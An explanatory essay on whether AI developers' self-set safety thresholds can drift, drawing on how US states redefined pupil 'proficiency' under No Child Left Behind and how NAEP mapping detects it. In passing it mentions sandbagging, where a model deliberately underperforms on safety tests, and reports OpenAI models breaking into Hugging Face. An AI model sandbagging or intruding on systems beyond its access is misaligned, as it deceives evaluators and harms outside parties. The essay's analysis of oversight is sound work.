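# Can AI developers' self-set safety thresholds drift? Lessons from states that redefined proficiency

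## What does it mean for an AI developer to set its own passing bar?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on catastrophic risk, known as safety frameworks. Each framework sets out which model abilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in December 2023. California and the European Union now have laws that bear on such frameworks, but each company still defines "dangerous", runs the tests and decides whether its own model meets the definition.

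American states had a similar power in the 2000s. Each state set its own standard for a "proficient" pupil, and its schools faced penalties when too few pupils met it.

### Three kinds of bar

A capability threshold is a described level of model ability that, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger argument that the model is safe. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it needs only a broad goal to plan a novel kind of cyberattack on "hardened" (well-defended) targets and carry it out from start to finish. Some thresholds contain numbers. In AI self-improvement, one sign of Critical is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But most thresholds depend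 on words like "hardened", "novel" or "significantly", which somebody has to interpret.

A risk threshold is the level of expected harm, after accounting for safeguards, above which a developer says it should not proceed. OpenAI states one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written to meet the new laws. It says that if the remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels, the model is not deployed" until further measures bring them down. The harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not say how probable such an incident must be before the risk becomes unacceptable, so outsiders have no number to check.

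The safeguard standard is the protection that must be in place once a model reaches a capability threshold. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters on requests and answers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first such system. It also promises access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security measures against model theft. OpenAI's standard is more general. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and the company gives a long list of possible safeguards as examples.

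A developer applies the three bars in order. A model that stays under every capability threshold needs no new safeguards. If a model crosses one, it must meet the safeguard standard, and the developer then decides whether the remaining risk falls under the risk threshold. Each step ends in a verdict, which is the developer's decision on whether a given model has crossed a threshold or met a standard.

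### Who writes, tests, decides and pays

Running such a system involves four roles. At OpenAI and Anthropic they fall as follows.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews changes; the CEO or a delegate decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |
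| Choosing the tests | OpenAI's own team builds or adopts them; the advisory group can ask for deeper ones | Anthropic's own experts carry out the assessment |
| Giving the verdict | The advisory group recommends; the CEO or a delegate decides; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Trust |
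| Bearing the cost of a crossing | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Each company fills all four roles itself, and largely the same few people hold the first and the third. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the advisory group and can act without its advice. The companies do have some internal checks. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, needs the explicit approval of the board and the Trust when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

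Events at OpenAI in August 2026 gave a fair idea of how much crossing a safety threshold disrupts a developer's work. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from graded attempts) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and the new monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power of the activity it covered. These measures were also partly a response to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for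 sharing AI models.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). A model can therefore cross the threshold and still be released. For OpenAI, the crossing took up some weeks and a good deal of computing power, and at launch only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. If the company mistakenly concluded that a dangerous model had not crossed the threshold, it would suffer little at first, and most of the harm would fall on people outside it.

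### Why raising a threshold can make it easier to pass

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, split these roles between states and schools. The Congressional Research Service's *Educational Testing* explains that states that wanted federal money for disadvantaged pupils had to adopt their own standards and tests and define at least three levels of achievement, one of them "proficient". By the 2005–06 school year they had to test pupils in each of grades 3 to 8 in reading and mathematics, and they used the results to judge whether schools were making "adequate yearly progress". The state chose the cut score, the test score at or above which a pupil counted as proficient, and schools faced the consequences if too few pupils reached it. States also had to take part every two years in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of a sample of pupils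 that carries no consequences for them or their schools.

A state loosens its proficiency standard by lowering the cut score, but an AI developer loosens its safety standard by raising the capability threshold. A pupil who scores 55 fails if the cut score is 60 and passes if the state lowers it to 50, which helps the school. A developer can carry on as before if its model scores below the threshold. If a model scores 55 on a test of dangerous skills, the developer owes stronger safeguards when the threshold is 50, but nothing new if it raises the threshold to 60.

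The same goes for the tests themselves. A school gains from an easier test and from pupils who have practised for it, whereas a developer gains from a harder test, or from a model that does not show its full ability. As a precaution, OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available, and to treating any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It also lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a safety test, as a problem it is still researching.

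Safeguard standards, like school proficiency standards, are easier to meet when the bar is lowered. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no pass mark with those figures. If it had required 95%, Astra would have failed, and lowering the requirement to 90% would have let it pass. Risk thresholds, like capability thresholds, become looser when they are raised, because a company that accepts more risk can release more models.

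The phrase "raising the bar" can therefore mislead, because it means more rigour for a school but less for a capability threshold. "Easing" and "tightening" are clearer because they mean the same thing in both settings.

### Four places where a bar can move

The most visible part of the bar is its definition, but the definition can depend on a baseline that is easy to overlook and strongly affects whether a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. If it changed that year to 2025, the same model would add less to what a novice could already find, and might drop below the threshold even though the description of the dangerous ability stayed the same. Anthropic has a similar baseline in a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, which uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for comparison.

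A company can also keep the definition and change the test. OpenAI sets scores in advance on its automated tests to indicate that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Harder questions, fewer attempts per question or weaker supporting software would all keep more models below those scores. A test can also understate a model's ability by accident. In October 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

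Even if the definition and the test stay fixed, the result can change, because scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold and someone has to decide how to treat doubt. According to OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level, so it began to act as if the model had reached it. If its rule had been that a model stays below a threshold until someone shows otherwise, the same evidence would have triggered nothing that week. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers, but conceded that confidently ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so as not to depend on that judgment alone.

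A company may keep its threshold, test honestly, declare a crossing, and then do less about it than readers of its framework expected. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. It had not yet specified any. With Astra, OpenAI paused part of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls, then set out what the safeguards had to cover in the same post that judged them sufficient. That judgment may well have been sound, but nobody outside the company could have compared it with a standard written beforehand.

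OpenAI may also reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the other company's. Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

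### Drift, justified or not

Threshold drift is any change that lets the same case pass more easily than before, whether or not the change is justified. The case is a model with given abilities for a capability threshold, or a given set of protections for a safeguard standard. Some changes may be justified, because companies wrote the first frameworks before any model came close to posing the dangers they describe, and probably drew some of the lines in the wrong place.

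A developer is justified in revising its standard when it has learned something that would support the change however its latest model had scored. Suppose experiments showed that novices who get excellent written advice from a model still fail at the laboratory work. A developer could then sensibly require more than a written test before declaring its biology threshold crossed, even if none of its models were near that threshold. If it made the same change the week after its new model passed the written test, without any such experiment, it would be adjusting its standard to fit the result.

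OpenAI's testing of Astra is a small, real example of the first sort. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recent ones. Replacing a test the model may have seen with a new one can only be expected to lower scores, so the change counts as drift by the definition above. But OpenAI had a good reason for the change, and it went on to rule against its own model.

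Other cases mix the two. Anthropic's first policy called for a round of testing every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. Its next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but the company also loosened the rule after missing the deadline. Anthropic addresses this temptation in its current policy, but only for its published safety goals, which it says it will try not to revise "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them".

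Rewriting safety thresholds as models approach them raises suspicion, but the timing alone proves little. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached them, and the changes it had announced by August 2026, such as wider monitoring and stricter isolation, made its own work harder. To find out whether a rewrite has eased the thresholds, one would have to apply the old and new wording to the same model.

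## What did US states do to "proficient" once schools were penalised?

Federal statisticians could check the states' standards this way because pupils in every state also sat NAEP. Their results only partly support the usual account that states made "proficient" easier to reach in response to the No Child Left Behind Act. Many standards became easier between 2005 and 2007. But over the next two years, more standards rose than fell in states that changed their tests, even as the Act's targets grew harder to meet. Several states have also lowered their standards since 2023, years after Congress replaced the Act.

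### What the Act fixed and what it left to the states

Each state chose its tests and cut scores, and also set a yearly target for the share of pupils who had to be proficient. That target had to reach 100% by the 2013–14 school year. To make "adequate yearly progress", a school had to meet the target in both reading and mathematics, overall and for each sizeable group of pupils, so it could fail because one group missed the target in one subject. The groups included the main racial and ethnic groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English.

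The penalties applied to schools that received federal money for disadvantaged pupils, and they grew each year a school kept failing. After two years of failure in a row, a school had to let its pupils transfer to another public school. After a third year, its poorer pupils could also claim free tutoring. After a fourth, the school faced corrective action, such as having its staff or curriculum replaced. After a fifth, the district had to plan how to restructure the school, which could mean turning it into a charter school or handing it over to the state.

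Congress had set the same final target for every state. But a state could revise its standards, adopt a new test or reset its passing score at any time, as Cronin, Dahlin and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *The Proficiency Illusion*, a report for the Thomas B. Fordham Institute think tank. A state with a high passing score therefore exposed more of its schools to penalties than a state with a low one, even if its pupils knew just as much.

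### How far apart the states were

The Education Department's National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) compared the states' standards in *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2007). For each state, it took the share of pupils who were proficient on the state's test and found the NAEP score that the same share of pupils reached. That score shows roughly how demanding the state's standard was.

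In grade 4 reading, state cutoffs for "proficient" ranged from 161 on the NAEP scale in Mississippi to 234 in Massachusetts. NAEP's "Basic" level, which denotes partial mastery, starts at 208 and its "Proficient" level at 238, so a pupil could be proficient by Mississippi's standard while scoring far below Basic. About 88% of Mississippi's pupils passed, compared with 48% in Massachusetts. The range was wider in grade 8 mathematics, from 230 in Tennessee, where 88% passed, to 311 in Missouri, where 15% did.

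These gaps do not show that any state had lowered its standard. States might have started with different standards, and NCES cautioned that some of the spread could come from reasonable differences in what the tests covered. NCES also ran the calculation on data from 2003 and got very similar results overall. If states were easing their standards in the Act's first few years, they were not doing it enough to change the national results.

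The gaps made the published pass rates hard to interpret. Using 2007 data, Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin (2009) estimated in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* that differences in the difficulty of the standards explained about 70% of the variation in pass rates between states. The link between how demanding a state's standard was and how well its pupils did on NAEP was weak in grade 4 and not statistically significant in grade 8.

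### Which way the standards moved before 2007

The best evidence that states eased their standards comes from the same report. Bandeira de Mello and colleagues mapped the 2007 standards of 48 states and compared them with 2005 wherever they had data for both years, which was 34 to 39 states per test. For states that had substantially changed their tests, they made 58 separate comparisons, each covering one state's standard in one subject and grade. The standard became significantly easier in 26 of these and significantly harder in 12. In the other 20, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In grade 8 reading, all seven significant changes made the standard easier.

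It is easy to read too much into the 26, because a single state that replaced its testing system could account for four of them. Education Week made this mistake in *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* (Viadero, 2009), which at first said that a majority of states had made their standards less rigorous. The newspaper later corrected it to say that, among states that changed their testing systems, tests became less rigorous nearly half the time.

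However, the 26 excludes any state that kept its old test. Viadero reports that grade 8 mathematics standards fell in 16 states and rose in four, while among states with new tests they fell in nine and rose in three. Some standards must therefore have fallen against NAEP without a new test. This can happen when the cut score stays the same but pupils' scores on the state test rise faster than their scores on NAEP, perhaps because teachers have prepared them for that test. More pupils then pass, and the unchanged cut score maps to a lower point on the NAEP scale. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, told Viadero that this had happened in most states.

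It can be hard to infer officials' intentions from a change in a state's standard, as Wyoming and Montana show. Wyoming's standard fell in both subjects and both grades. The state's NAEP coordinator said the old system had set a high standard with no consequences for schools that missed it, whereas teacher panels had helped build the new one around what pupils in each grade should be able to do. Montana's standard rose, though officials had not set out to raise it. They guessed that testing more grades and giving teachers more training had pushed it up.

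*The Proficiency Illusion* used a different test, from the Northwest Evaluation Association (NWEA), which thousands of school systems already gave their pupils. Cronin and colleagues thought it better than NAEP because pupils and teachers saw individual results and so had a reason to take the test seriously. They found that standards in 26 states ranged from the 6th percentile (grade 3 mathematics in Colorado), which about 94% of pupils would pass, to the 77th (grade 4 mathematics in Massachusetts).

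For 19 of those states, the researchers could also compare two dates, generally 2002–03 and 2005–06. About half of the estimates changed by no more than one standard error, and nearly three-quarters of the rest fell. Eight states' tests became easier in at least two grades and four states' became harder. The states with the highest standards, such as California and South Carolina, had the biggest falls, so the researchers described a "walk to the middle" rather than a race to the bottom. They acknowledged that teaching to the test, or pupils trying harder on the state test than on NWEA's, could have produced the same pattern.

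NWEA's own later figures are another reason to treat these changes with caution. *The State of Proficiency* (Durant and Dahlin, 2011), published four years after *The Proficiency Illusion*, includes fifth-grade figures for some of the same states and years. The earlier report showed mathematics standards falling in Arizona, California, Colorado, Illinois, New Mexico and South Carolina between 2002 and 2006, and rising in Texas. The later report shows the opposite for all seven states. The two reports do not cover identical grades, but such a neat reversal suggests that one of them contains an error.

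A third comparison, by the research centre Policy Analysis for California Education, covered 12 states. According to Teachers College, Columbia University's *Study Finds Widening Gap in Proficiency Levels between State Tests and NAEP* (2007), the gap between the share of pupils proficient on the state test and the share proficient on NAEP grew or held steady between 2002 and 2006 in every state but Massachusetts and Arkansas. In California, the gap in grade 4 reading grew from 15 percentage points to 27. This is weaker evidence than the federal mapping because it groups states whose gap stayed the same with those whose gap grew, and because a widening gap could come from a lower cut score or from pupils practising for the state test.

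### Passing more schools without touching the cut score

A state that wanted fewer schools to fail had other options, most of which parents would never notice.

Each state also decided how many pupils a group, such as those with disabilities, needed before a school had to meet the target for that group separately. A school with 35 pupils with disabilities had to meet the target for them if the state's minimum was 30, but if it was 40, their scores counted only as part of the whole school's result. Some minimum is justified because results for very small groups swing widely from year to year and can identify individual children. But a higher minimum also means that fewer groups are judged separately.

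Confidence intervals also made it easier for schools to meet their targets. The argument for them is that a group of pupils is a small sample, so a school slightly below the target may just have had an unlucky year. Suppose the target is 60% and a group has 50 pupils. Without a confidence interval, 30 of them must pass. If the state fails the school only when the result is below a 95% confidence interval around the target, 24 passes are enough. With a 99% interval, 22 are enough. The cut score and the published target are the same in all three cases.

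States could also postpone most of the required gains. A state that started with 40% of its pupils proficient in 2002 and raised its target evenly to 100% in 2014 would have had to reach 70% by 2008. If it planned to gain only ten points in those six years, its schools needed just 50% by 2008, but then had to gain more than eight points every year until 2014. Officials who chose such a path kept failure rates low at first and left the steeper gains to their successors, though Congress might change the law before those gains were due.

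Colorado reported its "partially proficient" level to the federal government as proficient, while using its higher "proficient" level for its own purposes. New Hampshire did something similar with its "basic" level until it adopted a test shared with other New England states.

Davidson, Reback and colleagues (2015), in *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind*, built a national data set of the schools that failed in the Act's early years. The share of schools that failed ranged from less than 1% in some states to more than 80% in others. Much of that variation came from how these rules interacted with each other and with features of the schools, such as their size and ethnic diversity. A large, diverse school had more groups that were big enough to count, and so more ways to fail. Most of these rules date from the start of the system, so they are better evidence of states using their discretion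 than of drift over time.

### Why standards rose after 2007

The direction changed in the next federal comparison, NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, which covered 2005 to 2009. The table counts only cases where a state had substantially changed its test.

| Period | Cases | Easier | Harder | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | 58 | 26 | 12 | 20 |
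| 2007–2009 | 34 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| 2005–2009 | 79 | 40 | 25 | 14 |

The rises after 2007 did not make up for the earlier falls. Over the four years, 40 standards became easier and 25 became harder. In 2009, the grade 4 reading standards of 35 of the 50 states were still below NAEP's Basic level.

Eight states did, however, raise at least one standard between 2007 and 2009, as Sawchuk (2011) reported in *Analysis Finds States Strengthening Rigor of Student Exams*. Mississippi, which had the lowest reading standard in 2005, raised all four standards that NCES measures, and its reading standards overtook those of most other states. Only New Jersey and South Carolina lowered any standards, and New Jersey also raised at least one.

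Durant and Dahlin compared state standards in 2006 and 2010 on NWEA's scale and concluded that they had become harder about as often as easier. But in their table of 177 comparisons by state, subject and grade, standards fell by at least six percentile points in 50 cases, 12 of them in South Carolina, and rose by at least that much in only 22. They were right that most standards barely moved, as the other 105 changed by less than six points.

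After 2009, the rise in state standards became widespread. THE Journal's *Proficiency Standards and Student Assessments Vary Between States* (2015) quotes the acting head of NCES saying that, as of 2013, more and more states had standards at or above NAEP's Basic level. Between 2007 and 2017, the gap between state standards and NAEP's Proficient level shrank in every subject and grade, in some cases by almost half, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. In grade 4 mathematics, seven states had standards below Basic in 2007. By 2017 none did, and nine had standards at the Proficient level. AIR's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, a summary by the research organisation that wrote the 2017 report, adds that states' standards had become more similar.

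Officials have partly credited publicity for the rise in state standards. Joanne Weiss, chief of staff to the education secretary, thought in 2011 that the federal mapping reports had pushed policymakers to act. Peggy Carr of NCES later attributed the increases to states seeing how they compared with one another. Both worked for the department that published the comparisons, so they had some reason to view them favourably. But when the first report ranked Tennessee's standards near the bottom, a spokeswoman said the state had concluded two years earlier that its bar was too low and was already revising it (Cavanagh, 2007, *State Tests, NAEP Often a Mismatch*).

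By August 2011, 46 states had also adopted common standards for what pupils should learn, and the federal government was offering to excuse states from parts of the Act if they adopted standards that prepared pupils for college and work. It had also planned $350 million in grants for common tests. When states share a test, no single state controls the cut score. PARCC was one of the groups formed to write common tests. In 2017, its member states had standards closer to NAEP's Proficient level than states using the main alternatives did in three of the four subject and grade combinations.

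Common standards and federal waivers probably explain much of the rise after 2010, but they came too late to explain the rises between 2007 and 2009. States were still drafting the common standards in October 2009. Publicity, local politics and the intentions of individual state officials are more likely explanations for the earlier rises, though some officials may have acted early because they expected these national changes.

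### Lower standards again since 2023

In 2015 Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The new law dropped the goal of 100% proficiency and requires states to identify the lowest-performing 5% of schools that receive federal money for disadvantaged pupils. A state cannot reduce the number of schools in the bottom 5% by lowering its cut score, so the main federal reason to lower it largely disappeared.

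Some states lowered their proficiency standards anyway after the pandemic. The 74's 2024 article *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* names New York, Wisconsin, Oklahoma and Alaska as having done so, and Illinois and Colorado as considering it. The Illinois board of education approved lower cut scores in August 2025, arguing that the old ones had labelled pupils as falling short when they were on course to do well in college.

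Wisconsin gave a similar reason. Federal statisticians had ranked its standards among the toughest in the country in 2021, and a spokesman for its education department said those standards had made the state an outlier whose pupils looked worse than they were. A group of teachers recommended new cut scores closer to what the state expects of a pupil in each grade. The state also renamed its performance levels, changing "below basic" to "developing". A school official in Green Bay warned his board that the results were not directly comparable with the previous year's.

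New York lowered its cut scores in 2023, when it introduced tests for revised learning standards. It reported gains across the board in 2024, but its proficiency rates fell on half of that year's NAEP tests, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*. Most of Wisconsin's NAEP scores also fell while its state results improved.

Oklahoma has both raised and lowered its standards. In 2017, a group of 121 educators met in Oklahoma City to set tougher cut scores. The state superintendent, Joy Hofmeister, wanted them because more than 70% of elementary and middle school pupils were proficient on average, but only a quarter went on to earn a competitive score on the ACT, a college entrance exam. She told the public in advance that results would drop, and proficiency in grade 3 reading fell from 72% to 39%. Many local superintendents hated the change, and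 one still thinks NAEP is the wrong target.

The 2024 easing, under a new superintendent, went very differently. Proficiency in grade 3 reading jumped from 29% to 51% in a year, and the education department published the results without mentioning that it had changed the scoring. *State's Academic Progress Stagnant* reports that months later the department had still not formally announced the change and declined to comment on it. The news site Oklahoma Voice obtained internal documents showing that results would have been about the same as the year before under the old scoring. The department may have had a good reason for the change, but it gave the public no chance to judge that reason.

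Other states were raising their standards. Virginia, which had the lowest reading standards in the 2021 federal comparison, announced in 2022 that it would bring in stricter standards, tests and cut scores. Its education secretary said the state had not been telling parents the truth. Critics replied that the governor wanted public schools to look bad so he could promote private ones. Whether or not the critics were right, politicians can have their own reasons to raise a standard as well as to lower it.

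The recent easing has not undone the long rise in state standards. Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, found that most state standards were at NAEP's Basic level in 2022. Between 2019 and 2022, the gap between the highest and lowest standards widened in grade 4 reading and grade 8 mathematics and narrowed in grade 4 mathematics. In three of the four tests, it was still smaller than in 2013. In NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, which cover the 2023–24 school year, only three of 51 jurisdictions, including Virginia, had grade 4 reading standards below Basic, compared with 35 of 50 in 2009. New York, Wisconsin, Oklahoma and Alaska were within the Basic range on every test that NCES could map for them. But in grade 4 reading that range is 30 points wide, so a state can lower its standard considerably without leaving it. The full report, with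 a score for each state, is due later in 2026.

### Did the penalties cause the easing?

Mark Schneider, who ran NCES from 2005 to 2008, told Viadero in 2009 that, with the 2014 deadline approaching, a lot of states were clearly changing the bar so that more pupils would pass. Carr was more careful. She pointed out that some states had moved their cut scores on an existing test, while others had rebuilt their testing systems and so needed new cut scores.

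The disagreement is hard to settle statistically, because the Act applied to every state at once and left no unpenalised states for comparison. The timing of changes in standards is not much help either. Durant and Dahlin cite a review by the Center on Education Policy, a research group, which found that every state except Florida made substantial changes to its assessment system between 2002 and 2009. Many had to, since the Act required them to test more grades. With so many assessment systems changing, some standards would have moved even without the penalties.

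South Carolina is the clearest case of deliberate easing. In 2005 its standards were among the highest in the country, and only 24% of its eighth-graders were proficient in mathematics. The Act gave it nine years to reach 100%. The state superintendent, Jim Rex, complained in 2007 that its proficiency rates were low because its standards were so high. The state then replaced its test. On NWEA's scale, its fifth-grade standard fell from the 72nd percentile to the 32nd in mathematics between 2006 and 2010, and from the 64th to the 19th in reading. The head of NCES, Jack Buckley, said after talking to state officials that they "fully intended to set their bar lower" because they felt it had been too high. His account leaves open whether officials wanted to escape penalties or to stop looking worse than states with weaker pupils and easier tests. The Act created both problems by attaching penalties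 to the proficiency rate and making it the number everybody used to compare schools.

Colorado used a lower standard on the same test where federal penalties applied than where they did not. This evidence is less dramatic, but it rules out most of the innocent explanations for differences between states or between years. It shows only where Colorado chose to set its federal standard, not that the state lowered an existing one.

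The highest standards tended to fall furthest, which also fits the idea that penalties mattered, because states with high standards had the most schools at risk. But the same pattern would have appeared if states wanted to be more like their neighbours. Chance would also produce some of it, because an estimate that is too high one year will probably be lower the next.

Penalties were evidently neither sufficient nor necessary to make states lower their standards. The strongest evidence comes from periods when the pressure changed. Between 2007 and 2009, the Act's targets were getting harder to meet, yet more of the states with new tests raised their standards than lowered them. After 2015, most of the pressure was gone, but some states still lowered theirs.

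The penalties probably contributed to the easing of standards in some states. They probably had more influence on group sizes, confidence intervals and targets, which served only to decide which schools failed, than on cut scores, which also had other purposes. How much of the easing between 2005 and 2007 they account for is unknown. To find out, researchers would need records of what the people who set the standards were told and what they discussed, including in states that didn't ease their standards.

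## How can outsiders tell that a bar has moved?

Outsiders seldom get such records, but they can often tell that a standard has moved even without knowing why. The main method is linking, which places one test's cut score on another test's scale, as federal statisticians did with NAEP. A simpler method is to judge the same case, such as one pupil's answers or one AI model's test results, under both the old and new rules.

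### Placing a state's bar on the NAEP scale

A score of 60 on one state's test can't be compared directly with a score of 300 on another's, because the tests use different scales. But students at some schools in each state also take NAEP, and NCES used those schools to link the scales in four steps.

1. Look up the share of pupils in each of these schools who were proficient on the state's own test, and weight the schools so that together they represent the state. This gives P, the share of the state's pupils who pass.
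2. Use the NAEP results from the same schools to estimate F, the spread of the state's pupils along the NAEP scale. F(x) is the share of pupils who score at or below x.
3. Find the NAEP score that a share P of the pupils exceed: x = F⁻¹(1 − P). If 70% pass the state test, x is the score that 70% of pupils exceed on NAEP.
4. Estimate how far x could be wrong, given that only a sample of pupils took NAEP.

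The result describes the state's standard as a whole. It cannot convert an individual pupil's score from one test to the other.

Suppose 70% of a state's pupils pass its test, and their NAEP scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 240 and a standard deviation of 30. On a bell curve, 70% of scores lie above a point 0.524 standard deviations below the mean, so the state's bar maps to a NAEP score of 240 − 0.524 × 30, or about 224. Two years later, 78% pass, and the NAEP mean has risen to 241 with the same standard deviation. The matching point is now 0.772 standard deviations below the mean, so the bar maps to about 218.

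| | Pass the state test | NAEP mean | Mapped bar | Score above 224 on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 70% | 240 | 224 | 70% |
| Year two | 78% | 241 | 218 | 71% |

The last column separates real improvement from the effect of lowering the bar. If the bar had stayed at 224, about 71% of the year-two pupils would have passed. So roughly one of the eight extra percentage points is real improvement, as far as NAEP can measure it, and the other seven come from the lower bar.

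In *One approach to detecting the invariance of proficiency standards over time*, Qian made the same calculation for real states between 2003 and 2005. In one state, the grade 4 reading bar fell from 212 to 202 on the NAEP scale. About 71% of the 2005 pupils cleared the new bar, and 60% would have cleared the old one. The largest gap was in a grade 8 mathematics test, where 65% cleared the new bar and 44% would have cleared the old one. Qian did not name the states because nobody had yet investigated why their bars had moved.

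### How wrong the answer could be

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that a typical NAEP sample is about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, subject and grade. Pupils in the same school tend to be alike, so the sample provides less information than 1,750 pupils picked independently would. Qian allows for this by multiplying the variance by 2.5. On those figures, the one-point rise in the invented state's mean has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the real improvement could be zero or several points. The six-point fall in the bar has a standard error of roughly two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

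Error also comes from sources other than sampling. Each pupil answers only some of NAEP's questions, so NAEP scores are uncertain. Some schools in the sample have no usable state results, and NCES has to leave them out of both halves of the calculation. The state's own scores may also fluctuate from year to year, because the state links each new version of its test to the last through a limited number of shared questions. States and their contractors do not publish the size of the error from this linking.

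A more basic problem is that the formula gives a result for any two sets of numbers, even unrelated ones. NCES therefore checks how closely the share of pupils above the mapped bar matches the state test's pass rate in each school. If the two tests measured unrelated abilities, schools with high pass rates on the state test would have no more pupils above the mapped bar than other schools. When mismatches make up more than half of the variation between schools, NCES considers the mapping too weak to rely on without other evidence.

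### Three explanations for the same fall

Even a precise mapping does not show what caused the change. Officials in the invented state may have lowered the cut score, or kept it but introduced an easier test. Or they may have changed neither, and scores on the state test may have risen more than pupils' ability did, which is called score inflation. All three would produce the same pass rates and NAEP results.

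Published cut scores and technical manuals can often show whether officials changed something. But researchers may search those records harder when a result looks odd, and so find changes mainly where they expect them. Reardon and colleagues guarded against this by mixing cases where state and NAEP trends differed widely with "placebo" cases where they were close, then checking the records without knowing which was which. They found a few real test changes, none in the placebo cases.

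If scores rose while the test and the cut score stayed the same, score inflation is a likely explanation. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, describes two ways it happens. One is reallocation, in which teachers can spend more time on the part of a subject that the test covers and less on the rest. New York's grade 8 mathematics tests covered only 58% of the state's standards over three years, so teachers could neglect many standards without hurting their students' scores.

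The second is coaching, where pupils learn the quirks of the questions. Over four years, New York asked grade 7 pupils five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation. In four of them, pupils had to pick the largest of four numbers, all written with powers of ten. A pupil could usually get these right by choosing the biggest exponent, without knowing what an exponent was. Both methods depend on teachers predicting the test.

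### Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to their results on a new state test, and scores rose fast. Koretz and Barron's 1998 RAND report, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, examined whether pupils had really learned that much more. After three years, Koretz reports, the mathematics gains in grades 4 and 8 were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. After two years, grade 4 reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but not at all on NAEP.

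Scores on Texas's state test rose so much in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared those gains with the state's results on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, grade 4 reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the state test they rose by between 0.31 and 0.49, depending on the group. A gain of 0.15 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 56th, and a gain of 0.49 would move them to the 69th. The gap between black and white pupils shrank a great deal on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP.

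The Texas mathematics results are less clear-cut. Grade 4 scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, much more than they did nationally, so much of the improvement was probably real. Gains on the state test were much larger, but they covered 1994 to 1998, while the NAEP gains covered 1992 to 1996.

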